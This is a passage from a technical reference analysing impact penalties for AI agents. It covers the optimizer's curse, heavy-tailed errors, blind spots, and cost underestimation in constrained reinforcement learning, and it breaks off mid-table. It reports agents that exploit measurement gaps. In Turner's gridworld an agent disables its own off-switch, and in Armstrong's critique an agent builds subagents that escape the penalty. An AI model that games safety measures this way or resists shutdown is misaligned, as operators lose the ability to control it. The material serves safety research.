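The number of plans cancels out of the ratio between the first useful plan's error and the worst plan's error. On the log scale, this ratio is 41% in the accurate case and 82% in the noisy case. In the accurate case, the measure underestimates the first useful plan's impact by a factor of 1.9 and the worst plan's by a factor of 5.1. In the noisy case, the factors are 14 and 26.

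In the accurate case, about 93 of the thousand plans would typically have worse errors than the first useful plan's, compared with only about 4 in the noisy case. The ratio reaches 100% only if all useful plans have the same reward and the same true impact, so that only error distinguishes them, as in Smith and Winkler's three equal options.

*Why the tails come apart*, an essay on why the extremes of related quantities rarely coincide, gives an example in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and the two are independent. The richest person will be very intelligent, but probably not the most intelligent, because many more people are slightly less intelligent, and some of them are far more conscientious than the most intelligent person. Likewise, a plan with a very large underestimate may rank below one with a smaller underestimate that does less harm or earns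 more reward.

### The first useful plan is also less harmful than most

The same selection that favours underestimated plans also favours plans with few side effects. The expected value of ln I for the first useful plan is (σ_I²/σ_S)·m_n below average. The plan's true impact is therefore about 1/14 that of a typical useful plan in the accurate case and about half in the noisy case, so in both cases the operator does better than by picking a useful plan at random.

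A fairer comparison is between the chosen plan and the plan that would have ranked first if the measure had been correct. In the accurate case, that plan's true impact is about 18 times lower than typical, and the chosen plan has 1.3 times as much impact. In the noisy case, that plan's true impact is about 3.2 times lower than typical, and the chosen plan has 1.6 times as much, a much smaller factor than the fourteenfold by which the measure underestimates the chosen plan's impact.

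In this model, an operator who has to deploy some useful agent, and only wants the least harmful one, loses little by trusting a noisy measure. The 14-fold error matters if the operator could also decide not to deploy anything, because that decision depends on how harmful the first useful plan is. Armstrong and Levinstein's procedure involves that decision, since its purpose is to stop in a range that is safe, not just less dangerous than the alternatives.

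The reassuring part also depends on errors being unrelated to true impact. The room of a hundred vases violates this condition, since its measured impact rises far more slowly than its true impact. Suppose a milder violation, in which a hundredfold increase in true impact raises measured impact only tenfold, apart from random error. The first useful plan in the accurate case would then have a true impact about 6.5 times lower than typical, rather than 14 times lower. If measured impact didn't rise with true impact at all, the selection wouldn't reduce side effects.

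### Searching through more plans

An agent that considers more plans is more likely to find one with both a large underestimate and an attractive reward. Increasing the number of plans from ten to a million only triples m_n, but converting log errors into factors puts m_n in the exponent, so tripling it cubes the factor by which impact is underestimated.

| Number of useful plans | m_n | Underestimate, accurate case | Underestimate, noisy case |
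|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.4 times | 3.5 times |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.7 times | 7.7 times |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.9 times | 14 times |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.7 times | 53 times |

The same measure can look much better in tests on an agent with few options than it will on a more capable agent. In the noisy case, testers who checked the first useful plan chosen from ten would typically find that its true impact was 3.5 times its measured impact. If they used that factor as a safety margin for an agent that can search a million plans, the margin would be too small by a factor of 15.

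Yudkowsky expects Goodhart's curse to get worse as AI systems become more powerful, for this reason. In the model, the underestimate does grow as the search widens, but the chosen plan doesn't become more harmful, because the first useful plan's true impact also falls as n grows. In the noisy case, going from ten plans to a million roughly halves the true impact, from 1.4 to 2.7 times below typical, while the measured impact falls about thirtyfold, from 4.8 to 143 times below typical.

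The effective number of plans is also smaller than a simple count. A million routes across a room that differ by a few millimetres have nearly the same reward, true impact and error, so together they count as something closer to one plan. Nobody knows the effective number for a realistic agent, but the formula isn't very sensitive to it. Going from a thousand plans to two thousand raises the underestimate in the noisy case from 14 times to about 17 times.

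### Errors that plans share

An error that all plans share doesn't change their order, so it doesn't contribute to the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two options of equal value, whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the decision maker will then choose an overestimated option. If the errors always agree, the chance is 50%, and the chosen option's estimate is right on average.

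In the normal model, each log error can be split into a part that all plans share and a part specific to the individual plan. Only the plan-specific part belongs in σ_ε. If three quarters of the error variance in the noisy case were shared, selection would account for an underestimate by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 14.

Any error shared by all plans comes on top of the underestimation caused by selection. A measure that underestimates every plan by a factor of 10, with individual errors like those of the accurate case, will typically underestimate the first useful plan by a factor of 19. The shared error is much easier to find, because checking any few plans would reveal it, whereas the error from selection is absent from a random sample and appears only in the plan the agent picks.

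Whether an impact measure's errors are mostly shared across plans depends on where they come from. If an agent underestimates how fast the effects of all its actions will spread, all its plans will look too harmless by a similar factor. If it has a wrong belief about one type of machine, only the plans that use that machine will look too harmless, and they will move ahead of the others as a group.

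### Errors in reward

The argument so far has assumed that the reward u is correct. In practice u may also be wrong, because the designers specified the task badly or because the agent overestimates how well a plan will work. These errors affect the numerator of u/M, and selection favours plans whose u is too high. Eliasson and Fosgerau's simulations included errors in both benefits and costs, and the selected projects had overestimated benefits as well as underestimated costs.

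Suppose ln u also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The first useful plan out of a thousand then has a reward about 1.8 times too high. Its impact is underestimated slightly less, by a factor of about 12 instead of 14 in the noisy case, because some plans now come first for their exaggerated rewards and can do so with a smaller underestimate of their impact.

Two limits on the damage from reward errors don't apply to errors in measured impact. First, the reward has an upper bound in most proposals, so an error can raise a useless plan's score to at most 1, while M can be arbitrarily close to zero. Second, operators can usually see whether an agent has done its job. If the box is still on the wrong side of the living room, the operator won't count the plan as useful and will keep lowering the penalty. The operator gets no such signal when impact is underestimated,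 at least until the harm becomes visible.

The assumption that reward and error are independent may not hold, because plans that achieve a lot may use unusual means, on which designers are less likely to have tested the measure. In a discussion on *Low impact*, a page by Yudkowsky about limiting the side effects of AI, one participant says the important change is from a weak agent with dumb plans to a smarter agent with cleverer plans, where the cleverness may include some optimization for being "apparently low impact".

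If the measure captures a smaller fraction of the impact of more rewarding plans, the penalty selects for underestimates through both M and u. Suppose that doubling the reward halves this fraction, on top of the random errors already in the model. With a thousand plans, the typical factor by which the first useful plan's impact is underestimated rises from 1.9 to 5.1 in the accurate case, and from 14 to 26 in the noisy case. In the accurate case, a rising cap reduces this factor to about 3.8, because it doesn't select for high reward directly.

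All these figures come from normal distributions, in which very large errors are extremely rare. Even in the noisy case, the measure underestimates only about two plans in a million by a factor of a hundred or more. A measure that ignores an entire kind of harm would make such errors far more often.

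## Very large errors and harms that a measure misses

In the normal model, the first useful plan still has fewer side effects than most plans. But it can be as harmful as a plan picked at random, or worse, if very large errors are more common than in that model or occur mainly in the most harmful plans.

### Light and heavy tails

A distribution's tail describes how quickly extreme values become rare. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, the chance of exceeding x shrinks at least exponentially as x grows. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, this chance shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so eᵗˣ · Pr(X > x) grows without limit for every positive t.

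The effect of selection depends on how heavy the error's tail is. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider options with a true value V and a score V + X, where the error X is independent of V. Suppose someone keeps only the options that score above a threshold, then raises the threshold without limit. If the error's tail is light enough and V has no upper bound, the average true value of the remaining options also rises without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and V's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average true value falls back to what it was before selection. Kwa and colleagues call this second result catastrophic Goodhart, meaning only that selection did not improve the average true value.

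When V and X are normal with the same spread, a very high total most likely comes from each contributing half. When both are heavy-tailed, one extreme draw is much more likely than two fairly extreme ones, so nearly all of a very high total comes from one source. That source is usually the error if the error has the heavier tail.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) summarizes and extends similar results by El-Mhamdi and Hoang. When the goal is heavy-tailed and the error is light-tailed, optimizing the proxy causes no trouble. When the goal is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed, optimizing the proxy stops helping, and the problem worsens as the error's tail gets thicker. When both are heavy-tailed, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. When both are light-tailed, which Majka and El-Mhamdi call the benign case, the goal keeps improving,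 although the proxy hardly distinguishes better options from worse ones among the very highest scores.

### From a value to a cost

These theorems concern a value plus an error, while a falling penalty selects for the ratio u/M. Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a sum:

ln(u/M) = ln(u/I) + ln(I/M)

The true value is now ln(u/I), and the error is ln(I/M), which is the log error ε with its sign reversed. If the two are independent, the theorems apply without modification.

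Selection achieves nothing in the limit only if the logarithm of the factor I/M is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an underestimate by more than a factor of k shrinks more slowly than any negative power of k. A heavy tail in I/M alone is not enough. In the normal model, I/M is lognormal and therefore heavy-tailed, but its logarithm is normal and light-tailed, so a wider search still finds plans with lower true impact.

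Leaving out the logarithms doesn't make the theorems easier to apply. Neither of the two published measures can be negative, so neither can underestimate a plan's impact by more than the impact itself. Only very harmful plans can therefore be underestimated by very large amounts, which contradicts the assumption that error is independent of true value.

The case between the two theorems is the one where the chance of a large underestimate shrinks as a fixed power of k. The log error then has an exponential tail, as in the Laplace distribution, which looks like two exponential curves joined at a peak. The following comparison, calculated for this reference, uses the noisy case of the normal model with the same standard deviations, but with log errors drawn from a Laplace distribution.

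| Useful plans | Error distribution | Underestimate for the first useful plan | Its true impact compared with a typical plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Normal | 14 times | 1.9 times lower |
| 1,000 | Laplace | 86 times | 1.4 times lower |
| 1,000,000 | Normal | 53 times | 2.7 times lower |
| 1,000,000 | Laplace | about 11,000 times | 1.4 times lower |

With Laplace errors, searching a thousand times as many plans lowers the measured impact but brings no further reduction in true impact. Yet an ordinary test would barely distinguish Laplace errors from normal ones. The measure misses more than nine tenths of a plan's impact about 1% of the time with normal errors and 2% with Laplace errors. The gap is much larger in rarer cases, where the measure underestimates impact by a factor of more than a hundred. This happens for two plans in a million with normal errors and about 700 in a million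 with Laplace errors.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes N answers and a program returns the one with the highest score. The paper's model puts bounds on the true quality of an answer. This closely resembles the case of side effects, because no plan can do better than having none. As N grows, the true quality of the selected answer keeps improving if the errors in the score are normal, levels off if they are Laplace, and returns to the average of all answers if they are heavy-tailed.

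### How heavy the tails are in practice

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in reward models, which are neural networks trained to predict how highly people would rate a text. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model, then searched by optimization for sequences with unusually high scores. One result for random tokens was ambiguous, but overall the scores were consistent with light tails. They think this suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, although they could observe only the scores.

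Gui and colleagues tested real sets of answers from several fields where a computer can check correctness. Picking from more answers rarely made the result worse, and did so only in code generation. Both findings are evidence against assuming that every learned proxy normally has heavy tails.

Neither finding is much evidence about rare gaps in an impact measure. If a reward model badly misjudged one sequence in 100,000, a sample of 16,000 would most likely contain no such sequence. A deliberate search is more likely to find one, but Kwa and colleagues note that they couldn't search all of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. A formula for side effects can also have gaps because its designers left something out, and the tail of a random sample gives little warning of those.

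### Errors that are largest for the worst plans

If errors are independent of true value, selection can't do worse on average than a random choice. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a technical post on the theorems about tails, gives a short proof. For any given error, the options above the threshold are those with the highest true values, so their average true value is at least the overall average. Even heavy-tailed errors can therefore only remove the benefit of selection, on average.

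Without independence, this protection disappears, even if the measure is unbiased. Suppose a measure is exactly right for plans with a true impact below 100. For more harmful plans, it gives twice the true impact half the time and zero the other half. Its average is correct at every level of harm. But the plans with a measured impact of zero are all among the most harmful, and an agent under a heavy penalty will choose one of them. The post gives a similar example, in which the measure's errors for the worst options are enormous and equally likely to be positive or negative.

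Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a case in which large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. As the proxy rises, the expected value of the goal falls to its minimum. With one choice of parameters, raising the proxy threshold tenfold reduces the goal a hundredfold. The goal declines faster in this example when the error tail is lighter, so light tails alone do not guarantee safety. Gui and colleagues also find that normally distributed errors can make best-of-N worse than random selection when the errors vary most among the worst answers.

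*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) explains such failures as a competition between correct and wrong answers. If scores are normally distributed, wrong answers can come to dominate the selection despite a lower average score, provided their scores vary enough. Harmful plans could be selected in the same way as the penalty falls. The measure might assign them a high impact on average but assign a few of them a lower impact than any harmless plan.

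Making a measure more accurate for some plans can make selection worse. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and errors have a standard deviation of 2 for options with values between −1 and 1 but are zero for all others. If every option had the larger error, stronger selection would raise the true value without limit. With the more accurate measure, the true value approaches a limit, because noise lifts the scores of some mediocre options above the accurate scores of the best ones. The paper gives this limit as 0, but it works out at 1, since selection still favours the better options within the noisy range. If an impact measure is accurate for the safest plans and noisy for the rest, selecting for low measured impact could therefore reject the safest plans.

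### Regressional and extremal Goodhart effects

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) give different names to two ways that optimizing a proxy fails. A regressional effect occurs when a proxy equals the goal plus noise, so that selecting for the proxy also selects for the noise. They consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. The optimizer's curse is a regressional effect, and the calculations from the normal model all describe effects of this kind.

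An extremal effect occurs when selection leads to options for which the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two causes. One is an oversimplified model, which fits ordinary cases well enough but omits something that matters in unusual ones. For example, the chemical plant's impact is measured only by the mass of its waste, which is a fair guide to harm among reactions with similar waste, but not when the system searches for a reaction that produces very little. The other cause is a change in regime. For example, an instrument for measuring wind speed may be accurate up to the speed it was built for but read too low above it.

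An operator can roughly estimate the size of regressional effects by testing a random sample of plans, because the errors that cause them occur throughout the set. But the errors behind an extremal effect may not occur anywhere in the range that the designers examined, in which case calibrating the measure on ordinary plans gives no estimate of the error in the chosen plan.

### A blind spot in 10,000 plans

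A blind spot is a kind of harm to which the measure assigns little or no impact. Even a small blind spot can determine the outcome, as in this invented example. An agent has 10,000 plans with rewards between 0.5 and 1. The measure is exactly right for 9,990 of them, which have impacts from 1 to 100. The other ten have a true impact of 1,000 but a measured impact of 0.01.

| | 9,990 ordinary plans | 10 plans in the blind spot |
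|---|---|---|
| True impact | 1 to 100 | 1,000 |
| Measured impact | 1 to 100 | 0.01 |
| Highest weight at which a plan beats doing nothing | 1 or less | 50 to 100 |

The agent does nothing until the penalty weight falls to between 50 and 100. It then adopts whichever of the ten plans has the highest reward. The operator sees a useful agent with a very low measured impact and stops lowering the weight. With a correct measure, the agent would have done nothing until the weight was close to 1, and would then have adopted a plan with an impact close to 1.

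Smaller steps don't help here either. An operator would have to cut the weight by a factor of at least 99 in a single step to skip the blind spot. Raising an impact cap gives the same result, because the cap reaches 0.01 long before it reaches 1.

The first useful plan is also much worse than a random one here. If the ordinary impacts are evenly spread, random plans have an average true impact of about 51, while the plan selected under the penalty has an impact of 1,000. Selection always reduced side effects compared with a random choice in the normal model, but it increases them here because the measure is wrong only about the most harmful plans.

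The measure is excellent by most standards, since it is right for 99.9% of plans and captures about 98% of the impact in the set. Testers who checked 100 plans at random would have about a 10% chance of finding one of the ten plans it gets wrong, and they would need to check about 670 for a 50% chance. An agent with fewer options might never reveal the problem either. If the measure is wrong about one plan in a thousand, an agent with ten plans has a 1% chance of having such a plan, while an agent with 10,000 independently drawn plans is almost certain to have one.

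The example works only if the measure misses nearly all of the harm. If it captured even 1%, the ten plans would have a measured impact of 10, and the agent would adopt an ordinary plan first. Turner relies on this when he asks only that a measure penalize catastrophic plans about ten times as much as reasonable ones. The example shows that a very small number of plans can violate that condition.

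*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a comparable example in which a language model can produce three answers, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed reward scores them at 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the rare, worst answer has the highest reward. Training raises the reward but penalizes changes to the model's original probabilities.

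Under that penalty, the worst answer starts out rare and, by a calculation made for this reference, becomes more likely than the best one only when the penalty weight falls to about 0.006. It appears late because the flaw is in the reward and the penalty limits its effect. An impact penalty can't limit the flaw in this way because the flaw is in the penalty itself, so the bad plan appears at the beginning, while the operator still considers the setting cautious.

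Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can tell in advance when further optimization of a flawed objective will start to do harm, so developers of general-purpose AI need to limit optimization. Starting with a heavy penalty provides only part of such a limit, because it restrains the pursuit of reward but not the search for plans with a low measured impact.

### Plans with a measured impact of zero

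If a rewarding plan has a measured impact of exactly zero, it beats doing nothing at every penalty weight, so Armstrong and Levinstein's procedure has no starting point. An impact cap of zero doesn't exclude the plan either.

If the measure assigns zero impact to several plans that do have an impact, their true impacts don't affect which one the agent chooses. On a logarithmic scale, the measure underestimates their impact infinitely, so no plan with a positive measured impact, however good, can rank above them if the penalty is heavy enough.

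A measured impact close to zero is almost as bad as one of exactly zero. A plan with a reward of 0.5 and a measured impact of 0.0001 beats doing nothing at any weight below 5,000. If an operator started at a weight of 1,000, the agent would follow that plan from the start. Some tasks might have harmless plans with a measured impact this low, so activity at the starting weight doesn't prove that anything is wrong.

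The formula for relative reachability counts lost options and ignores gained ones, so an agent that only gains options has a measured impact of zero, whatever it could later do with them. Attainable utility preservation also penalizes gains, so its gaps are less obvious.

### What attainable utility preservation fails to count

Turner published many of the known gaps in this measure himself. In a 2018 post, he tried to show that no useful plan could escape the penalty entirely. By the post's first theorem, an action that changes how well the agent can achieve its own goal also changes how well it could achieve at least one other goal. If the auxiliary goals included every goal a computer could represent, the measure would always detect some change from such an action.

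However, the theorem sets no minimum for how much impact the measure registers, and an agent with only a few auxiliary goals may leave all of them unaffected. One commenter found the proof unclear. Another asked what would rule out a plan that serves the agent's goal well and is bad for people, but leaves the values of all other goals as they would be after doing nothing. The measure would register no impact from such a plan.

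TurnTrout acknowledged in the same post that nobody would know which plans the next increase in an impact budget would allow until they tried it. Critics had already found several ways to reduce the penalty without reducing the impact, and TurnTrout added, "There are probably more." To counter these tactics, TurnTrout proposed an extra penalty on any action that doesn't make the agent's goal more attainable than inaction would, reasoning that such actions serve only to lower the measured impact.

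In 2020, Turner considered a very capable agent whose single auxiliary goal is its own survival, with a reward of 1 while it is active and 0 otherwise. Changes in its ability to survive are a good proxy for changes in its power, because amassing resources or preventing a shutdown increases that ability. But the penalty formula doesn't count the agent's ability to pursue its actual task, so a plan that greatly increases this ability without changing the measured ability to survive gets a penalty close to zero.

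Turner thought such plans were unsurprising. Agents usually gain power because it helps them achieve their goals, so anyone who selects hard for plans that achieve a goal without a measured gain in power should expect to find the exceptions. This is the central argument of this reference applied to one measure, without an estimate of size.

His repair was to drop the separate auxiliary goal and penalize the agent for becoming more able to achieve its own. The two quantities can't come apart, he argued, because they are the same quantity. After several adjustments, the penalty for an action a in state s became

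λ · max(E[V(s′) | a] − E[V(s′) | ∅], 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

Here V(s) is the most task reward the agent can expect from s onwards, s′ is the next state, and Q(s, ∅) is the reward it can expect if it does nothing for one step and then acts optimally. The numerator counts only gains in the ability to earn later reward. The denominator is the expected reward lost by idling for one step, and it keeps the penalty from vanishing when an agent is so capable that nothing changes its expected reward by much.

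In a gridworld where the agent can disable its own off-switch, an agent using the earlier formula disabled it at penalty weights of 1 or below, while one using the new formula did so only at weights of 0.125 or below. However, the new formula defines impact more narrowly, so a broken vase adds nothing to the penalty if it makes no difference to the agent's later reward. Turner accepts this because he is concerned with catastrophes, which he expects agents to cause mainly while gaining power.

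Stuart Armstrong, the first author of *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, objected that the formula still fails to count power held by something the agent has built. If the agent creates a subagent, a second system that pursues the same goal, it can do nothing from then on and incur no penalty while the subagent does the work. Building the subagent ought to incur a penalty, but the formula compares each action only with a one-step pause. If the agent can arrange for pausing to leave its expected reward unchanged, no single step of the construction counts as a gain.

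Armstrong traced the problem to the agent's ability to restrict its own future actions. The formula defines power by what the agent itself could still do, so an agent that restricts itself looks weak even if the subagent it created is strong. *Subagents and impact measures*, his summary, concludes that a subagent mostly neutralizes attainable utility preservation, because that measure is meant to keep the agent's power low. Relative reachability is meant to keep many states reachable for the agent, and a subagent doesn't neutralize that effect. A reader replied that the two measures share the same formal flaw, but that it matters less for relative reachability, which was never meant to limit power.

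### Delayed effects and the baseline

The choice of baseline can also make a measure miss impact. Armstrong shows in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* that a subagent undermines every impact measure if the baseline restarts from the agent's latest step, even measures that compare facts about the world without referring to the agent's abilities. If the baseline runs from the beginning, a subagent does not undermine measures of that kind, because its effects still count as departures from a world without it.

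A restarting baseline can miss delayed harm in much simpler situations. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping and leaves it open, so that the wind later knocks over a vase. A measure that compares only the next states never counts the broken vase. At the step when the agent opens the door, the vase is intact in the next state whether or not the agent acts. By the time the vase falls, the baseline also starts with the door open, so the vase falls there too.

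Designers can fix this by simulating what follows from each action, but the simulation has to assume something about the agent's later behaviour, usually that it does nothing. The agent is then penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door behind it to prevent the breakage doesn't reduce the penalty. Lindner and colleagues recommend simulating a more realistic policy, such as the agent's current one.

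A baseline that runs from the beginning catches the delayed harm but misses a different one. In another of their examples, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The agent can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. This reduces the measured impact because the vase also breaks in the baseline, and nothing in the objective penalizes the agent for undoing the rescue.

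Doing nothing can be dangerous. If an agent driving a car on a motorway lets go of the controls, the car will probably crash. A restarting baseline includes that crash, so letting it happen has a measured impact of zero.

Errors can also arise when a measure registers too much. In a chaotic environment, an agent that merely moves around may change the weather, so harmless actions lead to outcomes far from the baseline. Lindner and colleagues point out that a measure may then fail to separate ordinary changes in the weather from a hurricane. Lowering the penalty's weight enough to permit normal activity would permit the hurricane too. The harmful plan's measured impact is well above zero, but no higher than that of harmless plans.

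### Whether the gaps can be closed

Turner largely agreed with Armstrong about the subagent but didn't think it was fatal to the method. He replied that critics had called one problem after another fatal to attainable utility preservation, and each had turned out to be a design choice that someone could improve. He cited Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of another success after n successes in n attempts at (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 6/7 after five repairs. He conceded that none of his other improvements had solved this problem, which was some evidence that it was harder, but he didn't consider the evidence strong.

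This is a reasonable answer to the claim that no repair is possible. It is less helpful to an operator who wants to lower the penalty on the current version, because the operator needs a measure with no important gap left. The repaired measures also seemed sound until someone looked harder, and if each of five versions turned out to have a gap, the same rule also puts the chance that the sixth has one at 6/7.

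A commenter on the 2018 post described the disagreement in similar terms. The commenter would point to a strange case, TurnTrout would show that another part of the design handled it, and the commenter would still worry because nothing showed that the design captured the underlying concept of impact. According to the commenter, settling the matter would take an argument that covers all possible cases. Failing to think of a bad case is weaker evidence, particularly when an agent may search far more cases than people can.

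Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, took a position between the two. He thought changes in the ability to achieve auxiliary goals were quite a good proxy for power, differing from the ordinary notion only in very strange circumstances or under adversarial optimization. He didn't think the proxy was safe for a superintelligent agent, because proxies can be gamed, but he thought it could still be useful. He was more critical of Turner's repair. He argued that without auxiliary goals, the penalty amounts to instructing an agent to pursue its goal but not in the long term, which is a poor proxy for power. He preferred simpler methods of limiting optimization for that purpose.

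Shah's exception for strange circumstances is large under a falling penalty, because a strange plan with a low measured impact will rank ahead of ordinary ones. But people found the loopholes described here by studying formulas. These examples show that harmful plans with almost no measured impact can exist, but not how often a trained agent would find one.

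## Evidence from agents that learn to estimate costs

Nobody appears to have tested the argument directly. A direct test would start an agent under a heavy impact penalty, lower the penalty until the agent did something useful, and compare the measured impact of that behaviour with its true impact. It would also make the same comparison for other useful behaviours, to see whether the measure underestimates the first one more than the rest. Turner and colleagues came close in their gridworld experiments, where they varied λ and kept a hidden score, but that score recorded only whether one known side effect had occurred.

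The most closely related measurements come from constrained reinforcement learning, in which an agent maximizes reward subject to a limit on its expected total cost. For instance, a robot might incur a cost whenever it enters a hazardous area. The agent doesn't know in advance what a course of action will cost, so it learns an estimate from experience. Researchers can then compare this estimate with the costs the agent actually incurs.

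### How the penalty weight adjusts itself

Many of these methods use an objective very similar to the one for impact penalties. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for acting in every state, with the highest value of

J − λ(Ĉ − d)

where J is the expected reward, Ĉ is the estimated total cost and d is the limit. The training algorithm sets λ, usually by repeating the update

λ ← max(λ + η(Ĉ − d), 0)

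with a small step size η. The penalty weight rises when the estimated cost is over the limit and falls when it is under. As *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, when the estimate is below the limit "the penalty is gradually relaxed".

An underestimate can therefore relax the penalty without an operator deciding to relax it. Suppose the limit is 25, the true cost is 30, the estimate is 20, the penalty weight λ is 0.5 and the step size η is 0.01. The update lowers λ to 0.45, whereas a correct estimate would have raised it to 0.55. If the estimate is always two thirds of the true cost, λ keeps falling until the estimate reaches 25, when the true cost is 37.5.

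Such a uniform error doesn't change which plan ranks first when an operator lowers the penalty by hand. Here, though, the estimate determines the value at which λ settles, so the error raises the true cost by the same factor.

Agents can also exceed the cost limit for reasons other than underestimating costs. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, showed that the ordinary update makes the penalty weight λ oscillate and overshoot, causing violations during training. Their PID Lagrangian method dampens this by also responding to the size of the current violation and to how fast the cost is changing. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, for a fixed policy, the best λ switches abruptly as the cost crosses the limit, even if the cost estimates are exact. Frequent violations are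 therefore weak evidence of underestimation, and testing for it requires comparing estimated costs with true costs.

### Underestimated costs in two standard methods

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compares estimated costs with true costs for two standard methods, the PID Lagrangian method and constrained policy optimization. The second resembles an impact cap because it looks for the best small change to the policy that keeps the predicted cost under the limit. To find the true costs, the researchers ran the current policy for 1,000 episodes and averaged the results. Both methods' estimates were consistently and significantly too low during training in several environments. The paper plots the gap but doesn't give an average factor, so it doesn't provide a value for σ_ε in the normal model.

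Gao and colleagues attribute the underestimation of costs to selection. When an agent exceeds its cost limit, the training algorithm moves the policy towards actions with low estimated costs, which favours actions whose costs are underestimated. The bias then spreads because the agent estimates each state's cost partly from its estimate for the next state. Actions that earn a high reward but break the limit can look safe, so the agent chooses them. The argument about impact penalties predicts the same kind of selection.

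Selection may not explain the whole gap. According to the paper's appendix, a randomly chosen starting estimate is likely to be too low wherever the true cost is high. An estimate that the agent hadn't yet corrected from experience would therefore be too low even without selection, and the comparison with true costs doesn't separate the two effects.

Gao and colleagues propose a remedy called MICE, which adds an extra cost near states where the agent has incurred costs before. The agent keeps a memory of those states and compares each new state with the ten most similar ones. A remembered state at distance l contributes 0.001/(l² + 0.001), which is 1 for an identical state and about 0.09 at a distance of 0.1. The extra cost is the square root of the sum of these contributions, multiplied by a weight that increases when the estimate is too low and decreases when it is too high. This weight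 also shrinks during training so that the extra cost doesn't permanently distort the estimate.

Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four tasks in which a simulated robot runs under a speed limit. They trained each agent for ten million steps and repeated each experiment with six random seeds. MICE significantly reduced violations and earned rewards similar to or higher than those of existing methods that respected the limit. On the running tasks, it stayed within the cost limit of 25 throughout training. Its cost estimates were also much closer to the true costs.

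General caution doesn't explain this improvement. Gao and colleagues tested that explanation by replacing the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. The agents earned less reward, and they broke the limit more often with a constant of 5 than with 3. The improvement is easier to explain if the errors were larger for some actions than for others, since adding the same amount to every estimate leaves their order unchanged.

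Training two separate networks to estimate cost and using the higher estimate reduced the underestimation but didn't eliminate it, because the two networks' errors remained correlated.

The paper includes a guarantee on how far a policy can exceed the limit after an update, but it is very loose, so the case for the remedy depends on the experiments. A calculation made for this reference, using the settings from the experiments, puts the allowance for error at about 1,400 times the largest expected increase in cost from the new policy's choice of action in any state. If that increase were 0.1, the guarantee would allow an overrun of about 140 on a limit of 25, less the extra cost that MICE adds.

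### An upper bound on cost

A year earlier, in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that SAC-Lag, a method that adjusts λ automatically and learns from stored experience, severely underestimated costs. Reusing stored experience reduces the need for new data, but much of that experience comes from earlier versions of the policy, so it may contain little information about the costs of what the agent does now. The researchers estimated true costs by running the current policy for 100 episodes. On both of their example tasks, the learned estimates were far too low and the agent did poorly at staying within its cost limit.

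Wu and colleagues explain why errors in cost estimates can do more damage than errors in reward estimates. An agent can still improve with inaccurate reward estimates if they rank its actions correctly. But the algorithm compares the cost estimate with a fixed limit, so even a small error can move λ in the wrong direction.

Their solution is to replace the estimate with an upper confidence bound, a deliberately high estimate that allows for uncertainty. They train several networks on the same data from different starting values, then add k times the standard deviation of the predictions to their average. If five networks predict costs of 18, 20, 22, 24 and 26, the average is 22 and the standard deviation is 2.8. With a limit of 25, k = 2 gives a bound of 27.7, so λ rises, while k = 0.5 gives 23.4, so λ falls.

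Setting k to zero led to significantly more violations, and on two tasks the agent never learned to stay within the limit. A very high k kept costs low but reduced reward. The full method combines the bound with a second penalty that steadies training near the limit. As training stabilized, the networks' predictions converged and the bound approached the true cost.

On one task, the upper bound didn't exceed the true cost early in training. Wu and colleagues attribute this to costs being rare in that task and therefore hard to learn. Blind spots could cause a more extreme version of this problem. If the training data contains no costs from some kind of behaviour, the networks may all predict zero, and their agreement would make the estimate look reliable.

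Wu and colleagues also tried the method on a real advertising platform, where it bid on behalf of 47,244 advertisers and had to meet each one's target for return on investment. The experiment covered 204.8 million bids over four weeks, with one policy update a week. In the last week, the method brought in 2.4 times the payments of the best alternative. Its violation rate was 17.3%, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for the others. The trial compared complete methods, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the upper bound.

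### Learning from a fixed dataset

Underestimates are harder to correct when an agent learns offline, from a fixed dataset, because it can't try an action and discover that the cost is higher than expected. In *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) use an upper confidence bound of the same kind to decide whether a policy is over its limit. They also train the cost estimate itself to err on the high side, and keep the agent close to the behaviour in the dataset.

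They compared their agent with several others on four running tasks. The table gives the costs for some of them, scaled so that the limit is 1. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag are offline methods that use a learned cost estimate and an adjustable λ.

| Task | Imitating the dataset | BCQ-Lag | BEAR-Lag | Guo and colleagues |
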